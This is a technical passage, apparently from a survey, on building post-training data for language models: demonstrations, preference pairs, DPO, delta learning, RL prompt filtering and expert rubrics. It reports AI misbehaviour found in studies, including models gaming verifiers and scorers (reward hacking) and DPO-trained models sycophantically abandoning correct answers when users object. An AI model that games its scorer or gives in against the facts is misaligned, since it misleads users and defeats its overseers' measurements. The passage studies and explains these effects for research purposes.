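They then trained a separate copy of the model on each category and tested each copy on other questions. The table shows percentage accuracy at its peak, usually reached after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

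| Facts in the training set | Best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5 | 41.8 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions about highly known facts, which it could previously recall every time. Training on maybe-known facts gave better results than training only on highly known facts, because it helped the model answer test questions about other maybe-known facts.

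The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late in training. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results, in which *D* is the training set and *N* counts the examples of each type that the model has learned:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

If the model doesn't already know half of the training facts, its accuracy rises to about 40.6% once it has fit all the known ones, and falls to 36.4% once it has fit the unknown ones too. A developer can avoid the loss by stopping early or removing the unknown facts. Meta and the Olmo 3 researchers went through their SFT data only twice, which probably limited the problem. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes.

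In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training fell about 15 percentage points from its peak, but training on the known facts alone caused no such fall.

They argue that the main cause is interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. This counts against the ideas that the model had learned to guess or had run out of capacity, since either should have caused errors with the codes too.

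Their remedy, self-distillation, starts with one pass over known facts. They freeze a copy of the resulting model, then train on all the facts with a penalty whenever the model's predictions move away from the copy's. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. If a developer doesn't want the model to learn new facts, it can instead update only the attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Both methods also worked on 15,000 ordinary demonstrations from Alpaca:

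| Training method | Answers preferred by a model judge | Loss of known facts from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.9 points |

The problem arises whether experts or stronger models write the answers, because neither has information about what the model being trained has already learned. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* argues that a teacher's answers mix its knowledge with its skill at following instructions, and that the knowledge is mostly noise for the student. Its method of generating answers is meant to pass on only the skill, and it outperformed the teacher's ordinary answers in all nine teacher-student pairings tested.

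Meta built demonstrations to fit what Llama 3 already knew. It took a passage from the pretraining data, had the model write a factual question about it, and sampled several of the model's answers without showing it the passage. Llama 3 then compared the answers with the passage. When they were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the demonstration. This taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise have answered with made-up facts.

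### Permission to train on another company's outputs

The strongest teacher models often belong to competitors, whose terms may forbid using them this way, as Databricks found with its first Dolly. According to Cornelißen's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission, and its commercial terms forbid using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model.

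In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it illicitly. It says they collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

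A customer can break a provider's terms without breaking copyright law. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can count as theft if nobody can hold copyright in an AI's outputs. The terms can still matter in practice, because the provider can close the customer's account without going to court.

They can also worry customers who don't train models. Cornelißen describes an anonymous post from November 2026 in which someone wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster suspected that the company's automated tests of its own product had looked like data collection. Nobody has confirmed the story, and Anthropic had not commented two days later.

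Some developers avoid the risk by choosing other teachers. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The Olmo 3 researchers took their traces from models that anyone can download. These models have their own licences, but a developer can run them on its own computers, without an account that the provider could close.

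## Ranked comparisons between answers

A comparison needs only two answers of different quality, so models too weak to write good demonstrations can still supply useful comparisons. Some recent datasets pair answers from two models without anyone judging the individual answers.

### How a comparison is made

The developer first chooses a prompt, often one already in its demonstration set. Most of the preference prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, came from its SFT data. A prompt is useful only if the answers to it can differ in quality. If every model correctly answers "What is 7 times 8?", a judge can choose between the answers only on style.

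The developer then chooses which models answer. Two samples from one model differ only by chance, so they may be hard to tell apart. Answers from different models usually differ more, but in style as well as quality.

The judge, who may be a person or another model, sees two or more answers (InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine) and records a choice, a choice with its strength, or a separate score for each answer. Well-known collections differ mainly in who judges and what they record:

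| Collection | Source of the answers | Judge | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Anthropic's models | Crowd workers | The better of two replies in a dialogue |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Successive versions of Llama 2 | Annotators | The better answer and how much better it is |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia, 2024) | Several models | Annotators | Scores for several qualities of each answer |
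| UltraFeedback (2023) | A large pool of models | GPT-4 | Scores for each answer |

HH-RLHF has separate parts for helpful and harmless dialogues, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be the most harmful one. People also label the data in HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2.

Separate scores contain more information than a choice between two answers, but somebody has to combine them to make a preference pair. Suppose one answer gets 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and another gets 2 for correctness and 4 for clarity. Their averages are equal, but anyone asking about the dose of a medicine should prefer the first.

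Ties also occur when a judge sees no difference between two answers. Dropping them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is simple but loses the information that the answers are equally good. The alternative is to keep the pair and count it as half a win for each answer.

### The pairwise loss

A reward model gives each answer a score *s*. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, the loss is:

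$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 1. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
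| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss depends only on the gap *d* between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. The size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(*d*), which is 0.73 at a gap of −1 and 0.27 at a gap of 1, so training changes the scores most for pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. This corrects mistakes quickly when the labels are right, but a wrong label moves the scores just as strongly in the wrong direction.

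For a ranking of *K* answers, the InstructGPT loss averages over all the pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is averaged over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers has the same weight as a ranking of four, even though it has six times as many pairs. If a tie is counted as half a preference in each direction, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the two answers' scores are equal and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1, so training pulls the scores together.

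In DPO, the score in this loss comes from the assistant's own probabilities:

$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO, and β is a constant. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 5, the gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss is again 0.31. But the loss is also 0.31 if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making good answers less likely, which matters when both answers in a pair are good.

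### Why reward models need fresh answers

RL changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Suppose an early assistant never uses tables, so no annotator has compared an answer with a table to one without. If RL later leads the assistant to put everything in tables, the reward model's scores for these answers are guesses, and RL will reinforce any answers whose scores are too high.

The remedy is to collect new comparisons on-policy, meaning between answers sampled from the model being trained. Meta gathered the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in batches, so that annotators judged answers from newer versions as the model changed. Meta updated the reward model with each batch before using it to score the next version's answers. A reward model can still learn general preferences from an old collection such as HH-RLHF, but that collection contains none of a new assistant's particular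 mistakes.

DPO depends less on fresh answers because it has no reward model that could give them wrong scores, and many DPO datasets consist entirely of other models' answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, still recommend mixing these with answers from the model being trained. For each prompt, they scored four answers from that model and four from other models. The model's own answers let it learn from mistakes it actually makes, while the others can contain better solutions than it would find by itself.

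### Labels from models

Interconnects' estimate for Llama 2's human comparisons comes to nearly $6 each. By contrast, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the developers of the open Tülu 3 collection spent about $10,000 to have GPT-4o judge answers to 271,000 prompts, or less than four cents per prompt.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early method for comparing answers with a model. The model reads two answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to prefer the less harmful answer, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. These choices become training data for a reward model. People write the principles but do not judge the individual pairs. UltraFeedback applied model judging to general requests, and Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 built on its approach.

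He and colleagues tested how best to ask a model for its judgment. Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 0 to 9 under several sets of instructions, and the researchers used the resulting pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by DPO. The simplest instructions worked best:

| How the judge scored the answers | Average test score after DPO |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 34.0 |
| One answer at a time | 43.5 |
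| Two answers side by side | 41.5 |
| Side by side, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.3 |

They suspect that two answers at once overload the judge and that a checklist limits what it considers. Averaging five randomly sampled scores also gave results 1.9 points lower than taking the judge's single most likely score. Training on Llama's labels gave results 1.4 points higher than training on those of a specialised reward model, although the reward model was the more accurate judge. It scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better answer, while Llama scored 84.0.

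Model judges have known biases. They tend to prefer long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and text that resembles their own, and the order of the answers can also affect their scores. To deal with order effects, He et al. showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may also be more complete. In about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept chat and multi-turn pairs only if the two answers differed in length by 100 tokens or less. This lowered scores on mathematics tests, where long working helps, but the researchers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pairs also performed better after RL.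 The researchers suggest that a more concise model makes better use of the limited answer length in RL.

A judge does not have to be large. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a model of only 125 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then weighted each pair by the small model's confidence, which they calculate from its score gap *d*:

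$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(d) - 0.5\big)$$

A gap of 1 between the two scores gives a pair a weight of 0.46, a gap of 3 gives 0.91, and a pair with equal scores has no effect. Models trained this way did better than models trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels, and the result held with only 20% of the labels, or about 34,000 pairs. One possible reason is that human choices between similar answers are often close to random, and the weighting gives these pairs less influence. But Afzali and colleagues report only a single run of each experiment, and they measured success by how often another reward model scored the trained model's answer above the one from before DPO. That reward model may have scored answers in much the same way as the small judge, so the result does not establish that people would prefer the answers too.

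Another possibility is to send only some pairs to people and have AI label the rest. HyPER, a system described in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), uses a model to predict how well a given division of labels between people and AI will work, and routes each pair accordingly. This makes most sense if human judgment is much better on some kinds of pair and no better on others.

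### Delta learning

The easiest way to label a pair of answers is by which model wrote each one. In delta learning, a stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker one writes every rejected answer, and nobody compares the two. The "delta" is the difference in quality. Geng and colleagues proposed that a model can learn from this difference even if the chosen answers are no better than its own.

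They demonstrated the idea with an easily counted feature, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Before training, a small Llama 3.2 model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections over another with 3 | 6.1 |

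Imitation moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, far past anything in the data. After DPO, the model made nearly every word a new heading. The experiment shows how strong the effect is and what can happen if the difference includes something the developer did not intend.

The same effect holds for general quality. Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 model after SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. Training it on the original preference data, which had answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. The researchers then replaced those pairs with ones in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected one, and reached 63.4. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, almost the same as the starting model. Generating the new data took about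 6% of the computing used to generate the original data.

Model size is a noisy label because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and using them instead gave a similar average of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let α be how closely a model points in the same direction as a perfect classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. For a student α₀ and two teachers α_c and α_r, the useful part of the training signal is:

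$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though the student is better than both teachers. The student improves as long as this signal is larger than the noise from teachers' errors that match its own. With very many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely match, so the noise is usually small. A language model is far more complicated, though, and its teachers' errors may be systematic.

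For Olmo 3 Think, a large practical test, Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 pairs, taking the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both with their reasoning. The usual method needs a varied pool of models, but few open models showed their reasoning. The table gives results for a development version with 7 billion parameters, including tests of contest mathematics (AIME 2024) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

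| Training | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.3 | 71.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its score on every test, while training it with DPO to prefer them to the weak answers raised its average. However, instruction following fell slightly more with DPO than with imitation. In a separate experiment, the average score was 74.1 when RL followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly.

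Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the chosen answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. The result supports the claim that pairs can be useful when more imitation isn't. However, the theory is about two weak teachers improving a stronger student, and here Qwen3 32B was much better than the student, averaging 83.2 on these tests.

### What else a fixed pair of models teaches

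If the same model always writes the chosen answer, all of its habits become associated with being chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how useful such a habit is as a shortcut. If the two models show a feature in a share *p*_c and *p*_r of their answers, guessing the label from that feature alone is correct with probability:

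$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Bullet points then predict the label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't change this. If many models write the answers and a judge picks the better one, a bulleted answer is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the label less well. They remain predictive only to the extent that better answers have more of them.

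Some of the shortcuts they found were large. Answers from Qwen3 4B were longer than those from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. Answers from paired OLMo 2 models were almost the same length but could still be told apart by their formatting. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, ranked chosen answers above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

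Models trained on the pairs also performed worse. Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for a small OLMo 2 model, with answers from many models and labels from a judge, and generated new answers to its prompts with fixed pairs. The original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Models from other families showed a similar gap. During training, the models learned to order the fixed pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than the judged ones but did no better on tests, as one would expect if they were learning shortcuts.

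The researchers then drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, and ranked the models by their test results. This improved the average for three of the four models they trained, but the averages remained well below those from the judged data.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using a single pair of models. The two groups used different teachers and mostly different students, and Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. Delta learning can work, but a developer cannot assume that every pairing of a large and a small model from the same family will work.

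Some side effects do not show up in the text. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly, then had a user object, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

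About half of its preference data came from delta learning with the two Qwen3 models, and nearly all the rest came from GPT-4.1's judgments of answers by 23 models. Training on the delta pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. When the researchers reversed the delta pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the smaller Qwen3 model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

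This seems to happen because Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the student gave in. Yet the dataset contains almost nothing that resembles the behaviour. Only 4% of its examples are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11, usually with good reason. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Developers who read through such data for faults would find nothing wrong, so they also have to test the teachers.

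Mixing sources reduces the problem but does not remove it, because more capable models tend to give in more often and also write most of the answers that judges choose. Training models to imitate the chosen answers raised the rate much less than DPO did.

### How different the two answers should be

A pair teaches little if both answers are equally good. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this when they updated the older OLMo 2 method with a better judge and better models. On nine tests, the average for a development version of Olmo 3 Instruct changed as follows:

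| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using the better models didn't help until the researchers deliberately made the rejected answers worse. They think the first version failed because nearly all the answers were good. The judged and delta pairs also improved different skills, which would explain why combining them worked best.

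Geng and colleagues tested how the contrast in quality between chosen and rejected answers affects training. They paired answers from seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible combinations, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the Tülu 3 student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In these cases, the probabilities of both answers fell during training, so the student may have been unlearning good answers along with slightly less good ones.

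*AIR* instead recommends pairs in which both answers score high, with a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points on a ten-point scale, because a very large gap makes the comparison trivial. It also recommends prompts on which different models' answers receive similar scores, since these require finer distinctions. Choosing prompts this way improved results by 1.1 points, better annotation by 1.8, and better pairs by 2.5. Together, the three changes raised the average by 5.3 points with only 14,000 pairs.

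In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 prompts with combinations of 23 kinds of condition that a program can check, so they could measure answer quality exactly. High-contrast pairs generally worked better than low-contrast pairs, but a mix of both often worked best. Training on moderately difficult prompts generalised better to other tasks. Using chosen and rejected answers that began with the same text brought small but consistent gains, perhaps because such pairs isolate the point where one answer goes wrong.

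The advice conflicts less than it seems to. Olmo 3's first attempt had too little contrast, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments widening the gap stopped helping beyond a certain point. A gap of 2 or 3 points out of 9 is still a clear difference. The scales and judges differ too much for one group's threshold to apply to another's data.

### Checking and filtering existing pairs

Developers often reuse published pairs, whose labels may be wrong. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open datasets with a reward model that had not been used to make them. In four of the five (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, where a syntax error or missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot.

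That does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes and even human annotators often disagree about a pair. Many disagreements probably involve answers of nearly equal quality. In HelpSteer, where the chosen answer has the higher average of several human scores, the reward model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly the same score.

Removing the disputed pairs was part of a recipe that did improve training. Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix, in three steps:

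1. **Filter.** They kept pairs with a well-written prompt that was not very easy, and only if the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.
2. **Restore mathematics and code.** The first version did worse than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, on code and precise instructions. They added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label.
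3. **Restore general requests.** They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring answers, accepting prompts of average quality.

The final set has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. The table gives average scores on 14 tests for two of the models they trained:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
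| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also gave the best results on six other models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. Djuhera and colleagues found that no single filter was enough, so cleaner labels alone cannot explain the gain. The first version's strict filter had removed many ordinary questions along with the doubtful pairs, and some of those questions had to be restored for the model to perform well.

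## Prompt sets for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model keeps writing new answers during training, so they can't be judged in advance like the two answers in a preference pair. Each prompt therefore needs a reward model, verifier or rubric that can score any answer, but it doesn't need a demonstration.

### Prompts scored by a reward model

RL with a reward model needs only a list of prompts, such as the 31,144 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The expensive part is collecting the comparisons that train the reward model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, which RL then reinforces.

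A developer can instruct a general language model to grade answers in place of the reward model. This avoids the need to collect comparisons but does not remove these biases.

### Olmo 3's prompts and their scorers

Ettinger and colleagues used verifiers for three of the four domains in the RL set for Olmo 3 Think, which has 104,869 prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Supplied with the prompt | Scorer | Score |
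|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | The correct result | A program that compares results | 0 or 1 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Up to five conditions | A program that checks each condition | 1 if all are met, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Test cases | A program that runs the tests | Share passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| General chat | 21,387 | For some, a reference answer | Qwen3 32B, a language model | 0 to 1 |

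Half of the mathematics problems come from OMEGA, and the rest come from four other public collections. The program that checks the answers uses algebra software, so it can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For code, the researchers tried both ways of scoring.

Code needed the most preparation, because many public programming problems have no usable tests. Two of the four code collections, with 11,040 of the prompts, already had them. For the other 12,070, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to produce tests:

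1. **Rewrite the problem.** GPT-4.1 makes it specify either a function to write or a program that reads input and prints output.
2. **Write a solution.** If the original dataset has one, GPT-4.1 sees it.
3. **Write test cases.**
4. **Run the tests on the solution.** The researchers kept a problem only if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and they deleted the tests that failed.

One filtering rule keeps a problem if its solution passes nine of ten tests, but deletes the failed test. If the solution passes only eight, the rule removes the problem. This rule treats the solution as right whenever it disagrees with a test. If the solution has a bug that only one test catches, the rule deletes that test, and RL can then reward programs with the same bug.

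The chat prompts come in equal parts from WildChat, the Tülu 3 demonstrations, and a set of college-level exam questions with experts' answers. For the Tülu 3 portion, GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts for clarity and extracted reference answers from the demonstrations. The judge uses these answers as a standard, rather than the model being trained to imitate them. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each Tülu 3 prompt, and the researchers dropped prompts where the answers overlapped with the reference very little or almost completely.

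### Filtering by difficulty

Olmo 3's RL method has the model write eight answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage. For answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ in a group of *G* answers:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With scores of 0 or 1, eight answers give:

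| Correct answers | Average score | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If the model's eight answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so each such prompt wastes over 80,000 tokens on average.

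Before reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues therefore had the 7-billion-parameter DPO model attempt each prompt eight times, and they removed prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time, meaning six or more times. A prompt solved six times still gives a signal at first, as the table shows, but the model would probably soon solve it every time as it improved during training. The filter has no lower limit, so prompts the model never solved could stay in case it learned to solve them later. However, the researchers halved the number of prompts in eight types of OMEGA problem that the model found especially hard.

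Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. If the attempts are independent, a prompt the model solves half the time still has a 14% chance of being dropped, and one it solves three quarters of the time has a 32% chance of being kept.

During training, the software also discards any group of answers with identical scores and draws more prompts until the batch is full. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers relied on this and reused the prompts selected for the smaller model. One of their experiments suggests that the filter need not match the model exactly. A version of Olmo 3 that had not been through DPO did about as well on prompts filtered with the DPO model as on prompts filtered for itself. (The section on how many examples are needed covers RL on a single prompt.)

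### Instruction-following prompts alone and in a mixture

A verifier for precise instructions checks only the stated conditions. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) that a model can pass IFEval, a test of this kind, with nonsense as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c" when told to.

Ettinger and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on instruction-following prompts, its IFEval score rose but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, fell. Training on the mixed set produced similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval high. The researchers credit the chat prompts, whose judge kept rewarding well-formed answers. Single-domain runs also earned higher rewards during training than the mixture did but no better test results, which suggests that some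 of the extra reward came from exploiting the scorer.

In the final run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, RL raised IFEval from 75.9 to 88.2 and AlpacaEval from 50.6 to 52.1. But a mixed prompt set does not always preserve chat quality. Chat prompts made up 29% of the RL set for Olmo 3 Instruct, compared with 20% for Think, yet Instruct's AlpacaEval score fell from 43.3 to 40.9 at 7 billion parameters and from 69.7 to 59.8 at 32 billion.

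### How experts write rubrics

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or a business letter is tactful, but a rubric can break these judgments into yes-or-no questions. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifier is in effect a rubric with a single criterion.

The best-known case is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to evaluate models, not to train them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Models generated most of the conversations, and some came from people trying to make models fail. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something an answer should avoid.

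Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Depending on the type of case, two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, as did a physician and GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases would therefore reduce disagreement only a little, because these kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation.

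Companies now commission rubrics specifically for training. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells such data, and describe a set of 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. One expert writes the prompt, a reference answer and the rubric, and a second expert reviews them. A senior reviewer settles disagreements. (A later section covers what experts are paid.) Three of their rules address common faults:

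- **Judge the intent.** Suppose a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A criterion that takes the request literally would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The expert therefore restates what the user wants before writing any criteria.
- **Include the answer.** A factual criterion states the correct fact, so the grader does not have to recall it.
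- **Test the grader.** The expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the grading model agrees, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks again. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the grader objected to "his heart". The expert had to define alliteration more exactly.

Smaller projects use similar rules. The six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) had a handbook that required each criterion to contain one claim and an explicit condition for passing.

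### Training on rubrics

The usual score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Partial credit matters because a long rubric is very hard to satisfy completely. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 60% of the time would meet all of them in only about one of 27,000 answers, if the criteria were independent. If only perfect answers earned credit, every answer in nearly every group of eight would score zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

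Mehta and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of their prompts. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large that had not been trained on these prompts. The smaller model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two tests built by other groups. These results come from a single training run.

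Rubrics can also come from a model. Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science, and had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt after seeing a reference answer. They also took 3,500 prompts from HealthBench for training, which allowed a direct comparison with the physicians' rubrics. The table gives scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts:

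| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
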